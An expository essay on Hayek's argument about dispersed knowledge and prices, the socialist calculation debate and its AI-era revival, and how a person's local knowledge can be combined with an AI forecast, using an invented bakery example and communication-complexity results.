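# Hayek's Argument about Dispersed Knowledge, and Whether a Person's Local Context Can Be Combined with an AI Model's Advice without Prices

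## A person and an AI model who know different things

Dispersed knowledge is knowledge split among many people, none of whom has all of it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is dispersed, and that prices let people use it without anyone having to collect it. A person who takes advice from an AI model faces a small version of the same problem, because the person knows things about the case at hand that are in none of the model's data, while the model draws on more data than the person could ever read. The person has no prices to help them decide how much weight to give their own knowledge and the model's.

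### The bakery

The manager of a bakery must judge, the evening before, whether tomorrow's loaves will sell out. They sell out on half of all days. An AI model that works from the shop's sales records puts the probability for tomorrow at 90%. The manager has just learned that the city will close the street in front of the shop for the day. Such closures happen on 10% of the days when the loaves sell out and on 30% of the other days, and no record shows tomorrow's closure. (The figures are invented.)

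The closure is bad for sales, so the manager has a reason to expect lower sales than the model does. How much lower depends on these figures and on whether the sales records already partly reflect whatever causes closures.

Many decisions have the same structure. The outcome depends on features that the model sees, on features that only the person sees, and on chance:

Y = f(X, Z, ε)

Here Y is the outcome, sold out or not. X is the recorded features, such as the weekday and last week's sales. Z is what only the person knows, in this case the closure. The last term, ε, covers everything that neither the person nor the model could have known, such as a coach party that happens to stop outside. Because of ε, even someone who knew both X and Z would sometimes predict Y incorrectly.

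A better model of the same records would extract more information from X. It would still give the same estimate for a day with a street closure as for an otherwise identical day without one, because its input doesn't include the closure.

Z is the person's unrecorded context. The closure is easy to pass on, because the manager could state it in one sentence, but nobody has typed it in. Other unrecorded context is harder to pass on because it is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Real bakers use both kinds. In *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025) analysed almost a million forecasting decisions at a Central European bakery chain and interviewed staff. They found that the bakers deliberately overruled the AI system's forecasts, drawing on sensory impressions and on facts about the situation that the system did not consider.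 Some of the bakers' motives concerned the craft more than efficiency.

The division between X and Z is less clear on the person's side. The manager also knows that tomorrow is a Saturday, which is information the model also has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes both parties as drawing on a common pool of sources, and measures the overlap as the share of the model's information that is redundant given what the person already knows. Overlap can lead to double counting. If the manager raises the 90% because Saturdays are busy, she counts Saturday twice. In the paper's medical example, a physician makes the same mistake by adding the weight of a test result to a recommendation that already includes it.

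### Degrees of belief, odds and evidence

Because tomorrow happens only once, the model's 90% is a degree of belief rather than a frequency. It measures how strongly one should expect the loaves to sell out, given certain evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that philosophers and cognitive scientists represent opinions as probabilities of this kind, and learning as updating them. In betting terms, someone who believes at 90% that the loaves will sell out, and who neither seeks nor avoids risk, would pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if they do.

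Odds express the same belief as a ratio: the probability that a claim is true against the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 90% is 9 to 1, and 20% is 1 to 4. Odds are convenient because they make it simple to update on new evidence. The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

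Statisticians call the two probabilities in the brackets likelihoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* says a likelihood expresses "the degree to which the hypothesis predicts the data".

A flour delivery illustrates the rule. The van is late on one morning in five, so the odds that it will be late are 1 to 4. Snow falls on 60% of the late mornings and 15% of the punctual ones, so it is four times as likely on a late morning. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 4, a 50% chance that the van will be late on a snowy morning. Counting mornings gives the same result. Out of 100 mornings, the van is late on 20 and punctual on 80. Snow falls on 12 of the late mornings and 12 of the punctual ones, so the van is late on half of the 24 snowy mornings.

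Only the ratio matters here. If snow were ten times rarer on both kinds of morning, a snowy morning would still raise the odds from 1:4 to even. If snow were equally common on both, seeing it would not change the odds for the van, however striking it looked.

### A calibrated model can still be wrong about tomorrow

An estimate of 90% is useful only if events given 90% happen about nine times in ten. Estimates that match frequencies in this way are called calibrated, but calibrated estimates can still be useless. The loaves at this bakery sell out on half of all days, so a forecaster who every day said there was a 50% chance of selling out would be perfectly calibrated and no help to the manager.

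Local knowledge can improve on even a calibrated forecast. Suppose the loaves do sell out on 90% of the days when the model gives a 90% chance that they will. The street was open on most of those days, and the loaves may have sold out much less often on the few when it was closed. A manager who knows whether the street will be open tomorrow can therefore make a better estimate than 90%, even though that figure is correct for the group as a whole.

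What the manager would like to have is the pooled estimate: the estimate a perfect reasoner would reach with everything that the person and the model know between them. Amin and colleagues give a way to say what such pooling is worth. They define the value of a piece of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that a decision-maker could get from it by using it optimally. Write H for the person's information, A for the model's signal and v for value. What the model adds to a person who already knows H is then

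v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

This quantity is never negative, since a perfect reasoner can always ignore a useless signal. The same argument holds with the roles reversed, so the manager's news about the street cannot hurt a perfect reasoner who starts from the model's estimate. Real people have no such guarantee, because in the same framework a person who treats overlapping evidence as independent can make worse decisions with an informative model than without one.

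A pooled estimate can be higher or lower than both of the separate estimates. Amin and colleagues describe a case in which a clinician and a model hold separate evidence about a rare disease, which doctors treat only if its probability is above some threshold. Suppose one patient in a thousand has the disease, and each party holds evidence that is a hundred times as likely in the sick as in the healthy. Either piece alone raises the probability to about 9%. If the two pieces are independent of each other among the sick and among the healthy, together they raise it to about 91%. Averaging the two estimates would still give 9%, so the patient would go untreated if the threshold were between 9% and 91%.

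### Complementarity

The pooled estimate is a standard for a single case. Over many cases, researchers look for complementarity, which Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) define in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* as the pair having a smaller error than either the person or the model alone on the same set of cases. They distinguish this from mere reliance, in which the final answer is always one of the two original answers. A pair that exchanges information can reach a third answer, as in the rare disease case.

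The definition has two limits. It is relative, so a poor forecaster and a poor model can satisfy it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It also requires the true outcomes. The manager has to decide tonight whether to override the model, but can only find out next year whether overriding it helped on average.

A person and an AI model together also seldom do better than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. The experiments differed greatly, and those differences, rather than sampling error, account for almost all of the spread in their results,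 so the average is a poor guide to any particular bakery. It does show that a person and a model working together don't usually come close to the estimate that pooling their knowledge would give. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, likewise write that decision-makers routinely miss these gains even when the model's signal is useful. In their analysis, much depends on how the errors of the two relate. When the model tends to err where the person does not, a decision-maker can find strategies that guarantee an improvement.

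### Why "trust the model" and "trust the person on the spot" both fail

The manager could adopt a fixed policy of always following the model or always following their own judgement. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) treats these as the two extreme rules for combining judgements. Neither can produce complementarity, because a rule that always copies one party is exactly as accurate as that party.

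"Trust the model" is a good rule when the model is more accurate on average, but it can fail when a person knows a relevant fact that the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a famous example in the 1950s. A formula may predict very well whether a man goes to the cinema on a given evening, but it will fail on the evening after he breaks his leg. Forecasters now use the term "broken-leg" cues for highly relevant facts, such as the street closure, that a person would take into account and a model built on past data would miss. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) calls them a common and sensible reason for adjusting a forecast.

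Still, people often override a model without knowing any decisive fact that it lacks. *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids* (Fahse and Schmitt, 2023) examined more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions at a bakery company over 69 months. On the whole, the staff's overrides made the forecasts worse. This is evidence against simply leaving the decision to the baker, though forecast error was not all that mattered to the company. The system aimed to reduce error and, with it, overproduction, but the quantities it forecast fell over time, and sales fell with them.

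Research on grocery forecasts helps explain why overrides can fail on average and still be worth having. Kühne Logistics University's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* summarises research by Naghmeh Khosrowabadi, Kai Hoberg and Christina Imdahl on 30 million forecasts for a large European retailer. Planners changed about 5% of the AI system's forecasts, and only half of those changes helped. They often adjusted for the weather or for a discount that the system had already included, which is the double counting described above. When they had information the system could not have, such as a local event or a competitor's move, the chance of an improvement rose above 70%. Downward changes were rarer but more accurate than large upward changes, which were frequent and often wrong. A manager who lowers a forecast because of a closed street is therefore making the kind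 of change that more often helped.

A person who revises a model's yes-or-no forecasts improves on them only by correcting more errors than they introduce. If the model is right on 85 days out of 100 and the manager overrides it on ten, the total rises to 87 with six good overrides and four bad ones, but drops to 83 with four good and six bad. In a study of seven clinical cases, Campagner and colleagues found that a strong model can make good overrides scarcer, because people intervene less when the algorithm far outperforms them and so miss some corrections they could have made.

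A fixed compromise does not solve the problem either, because the weight on each estimate has to change with what each party knows about the case at hand. Suppose the manager always averages the model's estimate with a personal one. On the evening of the closure, that may give the manager's news too little weight. On an ordinary evening, when the manager knows nothing that the model does not, it gives half the weight to a less accurate guess. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, a paper in *Management Science*, identifies using a constant weight as a bias to which people are prone. Knowing which party has the better overall record is not enough to correct it. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that a rule based only on the overall accuracy of the two parties generally cannot beat both of them.

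### What could take the place of a price

In Hayek's account, the "man on the spot" needs more than local knowledge to decide well, and prices supply the rest in a very compressed form. Prices also carry local knowledge to others, since a trader who acts on something they have learned can move the price that everyone else sees.

The 90% that the model gives the bakery does not work like a price. It stays at 90% when the manager hears about the street, the manager cannot tell from it how much of their own knowledge it already reflects, and nobody who knows better can profit by correcting it.

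A price-like mechanism is a public number that each party can move by acting on what it knows. In the strong sense of the term, whoever moves the number also gains or loses depending on the result. One person and one model may need such a mechanism, such as a very small prediction market. They may not need one if the manager has a sound rule for weighing the news, types it into the model, or trades estimates with the model until the two agree. Someone must also hold the decision right, the authority to make the final choice, and it is not obvious that this should always be the person. The question is which of these arrangements, if any, can bring the manager close to the pooled estimate before baking starts.

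## Hayek's argument that local knowledge cannot be centralised

Hayek worked out his account of prices during a dispute about socialism. From the 1920s on, economists argued over whether a government that owned a country's mines and factories could run them sensibly without markets.

### The planning debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the dispute in 1920. A factory can often make the same product in several ways, some using more steel and others more labour. To find the cheapest, a planner must express steel and labour in a common unit, and Mises held that only market prices supply one. If the state owns all the steel, nobody trades it, so it has no market price. Hayek later recalled that people greeted this thesis with "a howl of derision".

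The socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set prices itself. Lange's board would lower the price of goods that piled up in its warehouses and raise the price of goods that ran short, until supply matched demand. In *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a 2026 post on the blog Streetwise Professor, the economist Craig Pirrong traces the idea to Léon Walras, whose theory of markets included an imaginary auctioneer who, like the planning board, adjusts prices until every market clears.

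Many economists thought that Lange had won. Boettke (2017), in *Hayek's Epistemic Liberalism*, calls Hayek's supposed defeat in the 1930s a familiar story and rejects it as a misunderstanding of what earlier economists had taught. Hayek's reply shifted the dispute from calculation to knowledge. Mises had also complained that socialism gives people too little incentive to work well. According to Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Hayek went further and argued that planners could not have the information they needed even if incentives were no problem.

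### The division of knowledge

When Hayek wrote *Economics and Knowledge* (1937), economists began their analysis from "data" (literally "things given"), meaning people's wants, the available resources and the known techniques. Hayek asked to whom these things were given. When a single person makes a plan, the data are whatever that person believes. When economists analysed a whole society, they used the same word for objective facts that everyone was supposed to know. This left out what most needed explaining, which is how people with different beliefs come to act in ways that fit together.

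Hayek illustrated the problem with house building. Brickmakers and plumbers produce materials for a certain number of houses, while future buyers save for a certain number. If the numbers match, everyone can carry out their plans, and Hayek called this compatibility of plans an equilibrium. If the numbers differ, some people will be unable to carry out their plans, even if every brickmaker knows the brick trade perfectly.

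Hayek called this the problem of the "Division of Knowledge" and thought it at least as important as the division of labour. People who each know only a little together bring about results that a single mind could plan only if it knew everything they know. In 1937 he couldn't yet explain how this happens. He wrote that economists were "still pretty much in the dark" about how people acquire the knowledge they need and under what conditions.

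Hayek also warns in the paper that plans can be compatible merely because some people have no chance of learning facts that would change their minds. A bakery manager who hasn't heard that the street will close has no reason to dispute the model's 90% estimate, so the manager's agreement isn't evidence that the estimate is good.

### The argument of 1945

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* gave Hayek's answer. The argument has six steps:

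1. The knowledge that an economy needs is dispersed. It exists only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces, held by separate people.
2. Much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and not general rules of the kind that scientists look for.
3. These circumstances change from day to day, and statistics leave them out.
4. Decisions that depend on them should therefore fall to the "man on the spot", who knows of the changes directly and can act at once.
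5. This person also needs to know how the wider economy has changed, because the decision has to fit in with what other people are doing.
6. Prices convey enough of that information for the person to act well.

Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. His examples of local knowledge come from commerce. A shipper fills the empty holds of tramp steamers, an estate agent knows which opportunities are open this week, and a trader notices that a good is cheaper in one town than in the next. He argued that knowing a machine is idle is as useful to society as knowing a better technique.

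People tend to undervalue local knowledge. Henderson (2024) gives an example in *Teaching Notes on Hayek, "The Use of Knowledge in Society"*. His dishwasher was leaving streaks, and a repairman who charged a minimum of $69.95 took five minutes to tell him to use powder instead of liquid detergent. The advice was simple, but Henderson hadn't known it, and his anger passed after a few minutes when he remembered Hayek's argument.

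On change, Hayek argued that national totals move slowly because people keep adjusting, as when one supplier steps in on the day another fails to deliver. He was answering planners who looked at these totals and thought that running a factory was mostly routine once it was built. These adjustments don't show up in statistics, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in place and quality. A country's flour total, for example, combines flour at the port with flour in the mountains, although a baker may be able to get only one of them by tomorrow.

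Hayek's conclusion that the person on the spot should decide depends on two claims, that knowledge is dispersed and that some of it goes stale or gets lost on the way to a central office. If everyone could send everything they knew to the office instantly and without effort, the office could decide just as well. Hayek compared two ways of using dispersed knowledge, bringing it to a central authority or giving individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together, and held that the better system is the one more likely to succeed. An easier way of sending local knowledge to the centre would therefore weaken his case without refuting it.

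### The tin example

People who know only their own surroundings may make conflicting plans. Hayek uses the market for tin to show how prices prevent this.

In Hayek's example, either a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world or a source of tin disappears. He deliberately leaves open which. In both cases, some of the tin that people used to consume is now worth more elsewhere, so its users have to economise. A few people know of the new demand directly and move tin towards it. Others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from still other sources.

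The effect then spreads to all the uses of tin, its substitutes, the substitutes of those substitutes, and everything made from any of them. For example, a cannery finds that tinplate has become more expensive and packs some of its fruit in glass. The glassmaker notices only that orders are up. Neither has heard about the mine that closed. They only need to know how much harder one thing has become to get compared with the others.

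The tin market works as one market even though nobody surveys all of it, because each participant's limited view overlaps with somebody else's and the relevant information passes through many intermediaries. Hayek compared people who use prices to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He thought it remarkable that tens of thousands of people use less tin without anyone ordering them to, but he did not claim that the result is perfect, and he noted that the system works less well when prices are rigid.

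### Knowledge that is scattered, tacit or not yet discovered

Writers on Hayek often treat three claims as one: that knowledge is scattered, that people cannot put some of it into words, and that some of it does not exist until people compete. Each claim describes a different obstacle to centralising knowledge.

Hayek's papers of 1937 and 1945 are about scattered knowledge. Much of it is easy to state. A foreman can report an idle machine in a sentence, but the information goes unreported when nobody asks in time or the form has no box for it. In 1945 Hayek wrote that such knowledge cannot enter into statistics, and he gives the reason that statistics lump unlike things together. He does not say that the knowledge cannot be put into words, and the word "tacit" does not appear in the essay.

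He came a little closer in *The Counter-Revolution of Science* (1952). In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), he wrote that nobody can formulate a merchant's special knowledge in general propositions or acquire it once and for all. But a fact that fits no general rule, such as that the street will close tomorrow, can still be easy to state.

The idea that people know things they cannot say comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher whom the Polanyi Society describes as Hayek's good friend. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with the example of someone who rides a bicycle well but has no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole (focal awareness) while relying on many small movements (subsidiary awareness). A cyclist who turns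 their full attention to the movements can no longer ride smoothly.

Recognising things works the same way. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but they learn to diagnose only by practising at the bedside with a teacher. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only in a film that showed him walking. Polanyi also cited a laboratory experiment in which researchers briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but they named the wrong ones when asked to identify them.

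Tacit knowledge in this sense need not stay hidden. Polanyi accepted that studies of people's movements can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, but he thought such studies were always incomplete because a learner still has to discover how to combine those acts. Even when people cannot put their knowledge into words, a camera or sensor may record some of the cues they use. For example, a baker who judges dough by its look may be unable to explain the judgement. A model might learn some of the same cues from photographs of dough, but someone would first have to take enough of them and record how each batch turned out.

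Hayek argued that competition creates knowledge in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He pointed out that nobody would hold a race or an examination if they knew the winner beforehand. Competition likewise reveals facts that otherwise "would remain unknown or at least would not be used". By competing, people find out, among other things, which goods are scarce and how valuable they are. A planner can't collect these facts with a better questionnaire, because the people who would fill it in don't know them either. Israel Kirzner concluded from this, in *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*, that one cannot treat the use of dispersed knowledge as a special case of allocating resources efficiently.

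Hayek also discusses tacit skills in the lecture. He said that a person's abilities consist largely in detecting certain conditions, and are not mainly ones they could "recite in detail or report to a government agency". People can use these abilities effectively only once the market has shown which goods others want and how urgently. He cites Polanyi in a footnote, but for an account of scientific research. Kirzner noted that by the 1980s the economist Don Lavoie was using Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge to restate the case against planning.

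Hayek admitted that nobody can test how well competition discovers facts in the cases that matter, because the tester would already need to know the facts. He relied instead on a broad comparison between societies that use competition and those that do not. A bakery's forecasts are easier to check, because the baker can see by closing time whether the loaves sold out.

### Computing power

In *Information and Economics* (1997), the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell answer Hayek's 1945 essay point by point. They object first to his picture of a single mind that would have to hold all the facts. They write that no planner ever proposed this, and that administrations keep their knowledge in ledgers, forms and computer files. They also turn against Hayek his example of the shipper who made a living from knowing about empty places on particular journeys. SABRE,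 American Airlines' computerised booking system, stored this kind of knowledge in a database, and they largely credit it with making the airline the world's largest in the 1970s. People have since come to take it for granted that a travel agent can look up flights between almost any two cities.

They then counted messages. Suppose that an economy has *n* firms, each with *m* suppliers, and that it takes *b* bits to write down a price or a quantity, plus two bits to mark the type of message. In each round of trading, a firm asks every supplier for a price, receives a quote, sends an order and gets a delivery note. That makes four messages for each link between a firm and a supplier:

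market: 4nm(b + 2) bits per round

Under the plan, firms begin by reporting which inputs they need for each unit of output. After that they report only their stocks, and the planners send out the orders. The first round costs about as much as a round of the market, but each later round costs about half. Over *i* rounds the total is

plan: 2nm(b + 2)(i + 1) bits

Over ten rounds, the plan needs 55% of the bits the market needs. Cockshott and Cottrell expect the plan to need fewer rounds as well, because planners can compute a path to equilibrium instead of approaching it by trial and error. They estimate that the calculation would take less than an hour on a supercomputer, whereas a market has to produce and sell real goods between adjustments.

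The saving depends on an assumption that Hayek rejects, that firms report their techniques once and the techniques then stay the same. If every firm had to send new figures in every round, the plan would need about 4nm(b + 2) bits per round, as many as the market. The count also leaves out the work of discovering the figures. It does show that centralising information can take little communication when conditions are stable and people have already written the facts down.

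Cockshott and Cottrell concede that some local knowledge is too specific to centralise, such as which worker in a plant is fastest or most reliable. They propose that the plant use this knowledge itself while working to a target from the centre. They agree with Hayek that the person on the spot should decide, but disagree with him about how that person should learn what the rest of the economy needs.

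Economists have also disagreed about how much computing power central planning would need. *Revisiting the Computation Problem* (Cwik and Engelhardt, 2023) cites Engelhardt's 2013 estimate that the 500 fastest supercomputers together would need about 10.5 quintillion years to work out the distribution of 80,000 goods among six billion consumers. Cottrell disputed the figure in 2021, objecting to the algorithm behind it. Such estimates depend as much on the method of calculation as on the planning problem itself.

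Faster computers remove one of Hayek's arguments. As Cockshott and Cottrell point out, *The Counter-Revolution of Science* argues that solving so many equations is practically impossible. The 1945 essay does not rely on that argument, because it treats the problem of someone who already has all the facts as "purely one of logic". In 1968 Hayek granted that an economy could produce more than the market does if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire were available in one place and entered into a computer. He thought the comparison unfair, because nobody knew how to bring all that knowledge to one place.

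### When a price is not enough

Hayek says that users of tin need not know why it has become scarce. Cockshott and Cottrell reply that users often do need to know. If the miners are on strike, a cannery should run down its stocks and wait. If the world is running out of easily mined tin, the cannery should start redesigning its packaging. Today's price could be the same in both cases. Production also takes time, so whether it pays to make something depends on future prices. A producer can try to forecast them, which requires knowing much more than today's prices, or can assume that prices will stay the same and often be wrong.

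A defender of Hayek can answer that some markets also set prices for later delivery. If tin for delivery next year costs much less than tin today, traders expect the shortage to pass. These prices help where they exist, but Cockshott and Cottrell set such markets aside as few and specialised. Even with them, the cannery needs at least two prices. Hayek's claim that the cause of a shortage doesn't matter holds better for deciding how much tin to use this week than for deciding whether to build a factory.

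Prices can also mislead because people treat them as information, as Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi argue in *Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm*. If traders take a rising price as a sign that somebody else knows something, they may buy for that reason alone and push the price up further, even though nobody has learned anything new. Uneasy Money's *The Understanding and Misunderstanding of Imperfect Information*, a response to a discussion of their paper, objects that many commentators miss important distinctions in Hayek's work.

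Hayek expected prices to be wrong sometimes. In the 1968 lecture he described negative feedback, in which people revise their plans when their expectations are disappointed. As Cockshott and Cottrell point out, he had also argued in his theory of the business cycle that a misleading interest rate can misdirect investment across a whole economy. His own work therefore suggests that people correct misleading prices, but that the correction can be late and costly.

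### Whether prices convey tacit knowledge

The philosopher John O'Neill questioned whether prices convey tacit knowledge. A price is a number, and if a baker cannot put a skill into words, it's hard to see how the price of a loaf could convey it. When a bakery charges more for better bread, its rivals learn that customers will pay more for it, but not how to bake it. Cockshott and Cottrell make a similar point about know-how in general. They argue that a firm may realise that a competitor produces more cheaply but have no way, short of industrial espionage, to find out how. They suggest that in a planned economy, experts from the better plant could go and help the worse one.

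The blog post *Hayek's Conceptualization of the Market as an Information Providing Mechanism* (2018) reproduces a passage in which the economist Nicolai Juul Foss called O'Neill's critique of the market a fallacy. Hayek's 1968 lecture suggests a reply on the narrower point about tacit knowledge. Prices only need to show a skilled baker what people want, because the baker can then use the skill to make bread for them. This supports the claim that prices help people *use* tacit knowledge, but O'Neill is right that prices do not pass on the knowledge itself, only its effect on supply and demand.

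In *Knowledge, Planning, and Markets* (2006), O'Neill later studied unpublished exchanges between Hayek and Otto Neurath, a philosopher and advocate of planning. Hayek accused Neurath of placing too much faith in reason. Neurath answered that they shared assumptions about the limits of reason and prediction. If Neurath was right, doubt about how much anyone can know does not by itself settle whether markets or other institutions should coordinate what people do know.

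### The revival of 2026

Advances in AI have revived the planning debate. Megger (2025), in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, reports a growing interest in planning among people who blame the failures of past socialist systems largely on a lack of computing power. In August 2026, Martin Sandbu, the *Financial Times*'s European economics commentator, argued in the newspaper that if AI delivers even part of what its promoters promise, it could become the "handmaid of the socialist planned economy" (extract in INDEP, *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate*, 2026). He writes that, beyond faster calculation, AI offers the promise of "transcending price information altogether" by predicting what people want and what they can produce at what cost.

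Pirrong's scornful reply on Streetwise Professor makes several arguments, one of which is that much of what matters never becomes data. How much someone values an afternoon off over extra pay, for example, is private and may change from day to day. Firms struggle to learn what their own employees know, and design accounting systems and pay schemes partly to draw it out. He asks why an AI system should find this easy if an employer finds it hard.

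His argument that AI is bound by its historical training data is weaker, because a model can receive new information after training, from a live feed or from a person who types a sentence. The Adam Smith Institute's *Does AI make central planning work?* objects that much information would be out of date before it reached a central authority. This delay was a serious obstacle for a ministry that collected monthly returns, but it matters less for facts that a person can pass on in seconds. It still matters as much as ever for facts that nobody thinks to report.

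Pirrong also points out that an AI planner would lose part of the evidence it relies on. Sandbu proposes to learn about preferences and costs from vast numbers of recorded prices, but if the AI system allocated the resources, the trades that produce those prices would never take place. A bakery can have a smaller version of this problem. If it bakes only as many loaves as the model recommends and sells every one, the records do not show how many more it could have sold, so a model that learns from those records may set its forecasts too low. This could explain the falling forecasts and sales that Fahse and Schmitt found at a bakery company, though there could be other causes.

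*AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025), which predates Sandbu's argument, takes a more conciliatory view. Zou accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, because it improves data collection, prediction and logistics. He discusses recent work by Daron Acemoglu and by Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig which suggests that AI may reduce the advantage of people with local knowledge. But he holds that "prediction is not discovery", and that simulated prices differ from prices at which people gain or lose their own money. He also expects some dishonesty, since people who know how a planner will use their reports have reason to slant them. He concludes that planning with AI works best inside firms, platforms and governments that operate within a competitive market.

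Electricity markets already combine central calculation with local knowledge. In the United States, as Pirrong describes in Streetwise Professor, regional operators run auctions in which producers offer power and buyers bid for it, with separate prices for each place and for intervals as short as five minutes. The operator's computer then works out which power stations should run, using bids and offers from people who know their own plants and needs. Pirrong likens this to the scheme of Lange and Lerner.

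## What a price does with dispersed knowledge

In Hayek's account, prices do at least five different things, though he writes about the price system as a single mechanism. A substitute for prices may do some of these things and not others, so anyone who wants to replace prices needs to consider each one separately.

### Five functions

Suppose that a large cold store breaks down and the wholesale price of butter rises from $6 to $7 a kilo. (The figures are invented.)

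The new price compresses many facts into one number. As with tin, buyers don't need to know why the price changed. A baker only needs to ask whether another kilo of butter adds more than $7 to the value of the croissants. Hayek argued that even a single planner who knew everything about a small economy would need numbers of this kind, because otherwise the planner would have to reconsider every use of every resource after each small change. Compression therefore reduces how much people have to think, as well as how much they have to communicate.

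Prices also reward people for acting on what they know. A trader who hears about the breakdown early can buy butter at $6 and sell it at $7, and these purchases push the price up before most people have heard the news. A trader who acts on a false rumour loses money. Hayek complained that people regard profits from this sort of knowledge as almost disreputable.

Third, purchases reveal knowledge that nobody has stated. A pastry cook may order more of one dairy's butter because it is easier to fold into dough, even if the cook can't say why. The order raises demand as much as one from a cook who could explain the chemistry. But other people can't tell from the price whether the cook had a good reason or placed the order by mistake.

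Fourth, a price makes separate plans compatible. At $7, the bakery makes fewer croissants, a restaurant fries in oil, and a dairy turns more of its milk into butter and less into cheese. The baker may blame the weather and the restaurant owner may blame greedy wholesalers, but they don't have to agree on the cause, because they all respond to the same price. A committee that shared out the butter would probably have to discuss the cause.

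Finally, a price can prompt people to look for knowledge that nobody has yet. Hayek called this "discovery" in his 1968 lecture. The bakery now has a reason to test a recipe with less butter, and the dairy has a reason to look for milk further away. The price only makes the search more worthwhile, and the baker still has to find the recipe.

A number can have some of these functions without the others. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain compresses thousands of measurements and helps a caterer and a tent company make compatible plans. But like the model's 90% for the bakery, it doesn't change when someone has better information, and nobody earns anything by correcting it.

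### How few numbers are enough

Economists have studied compression more precisely than Hayek did. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* explains that Leonid Hurwicz, in work published in 1960, defined a mechanism as a game in which people send messages to each other or to a centre, and a rule fixed in advance turns the messages into an outcome. Central planning and a market are both mechanisms by this definition, so economists can compare how many messages each needs.

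The classic answer concerns the messages people need to check an outcome. Suppose someone already knows an efficient way to share out an economy's goods, meaning that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off, and has to prove to an outsider that it is efficient. They announce a message, and each person compares it with their own wants and either accepts it or objects. If everyone accepts, the outsider can be sure that the allocation is efficient. In a market, the message consists of the prices and what each person gets. People accept if they wouldn't prefer anything else they could afford at those prices.

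With *N* people and *L* goods, a market can do this with

N(L − 1) numbers

as Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, explains. Only relative prices matter, so one good can serve as the unit, which leaves L − 1 prices. Each person's budget fixes the quantity of the last good once the other quantities are known, so it takes L − 1 quantities to describe what a person gets. The last person gets whatever remains and needs no quantities at all. For 100 people and 10 goods, that makes 9 prices and 99 × 9 = 891 quantities, or 900 numbers altogether. If people reported their wants in full instead, no finite list of numbers would be enough, because each would have to say how they rank every possible combination of goods.

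Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter (1974) and Hurwicz (1977) proved that no other mechanism can reach an efficient allocation by communicating fewer numbers than the price mechanism does. The theorem assumes that goods are divisible and that people's preferences are convex, which roughly means that they like a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of the two. It also has to exclude dictatorial solutions, because giving everything to one person is efficient, since any change would make that person worse off, and requires no messages.

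Another condition stops people from hiding several numbers inside one. Someone who wants to send 0.50 and 0.25 could alternate their digits and send the single number 0.5205, which nominally halves the number of messages. But a small error in the combined number can greatly change what it means, so Mount and Reiter required messages to vary smoothly with the facts they describe. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, compared several definitions of what makes a mechanism informationally efficient. Mount and Reiter's theorem is false under some of these definitions but true under others, including the one he considered most appealing.

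The theorem supports Hayek's claim that prices reduce how much people need to know, but it applies to checking an allocation, not finding one. Segal notes that finding a solution can take exponentially more communication than checking it. The gap is small for some kinds of goods, because sellers can quickly balance supply and demand by raising the price of whatever is in short supply, but other problems have no such shortcut.

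### Prices that nobody quotes

The older theorem left open whether a different procedure could find an efficient allocation of indivisible goods without using prices. Nisan and Segal (2006) ruled this out in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proving that any procedure that always finds an efficient allocation also reveals prices that support it, even if nobody mentions a price.

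An example from Segal's survey illustrates this. Two bakers want the same spare oven, which is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 dollars to each. The first baker says "low" if the oven is worth 0 or 1 to them, and "high" if it is worth 2 or 3. The second baker then either takes the oven or leaves it to the first. The oven always goes to a baker who values it at least as much as the other does.

| First baker says | Second baker | Second baker's value | Price that supports the outcome |
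|---|---|---|---|
| low (0 or 1) | leaves it | 0 | $0 |
| low (0 or 1) | takes it | 1, 2 or 3 | $1 |
| high (2 or 3) | leaves it | 0, 1 or 2 | $2 |
| high (2 or 3) | takes it | 3 | $3 |

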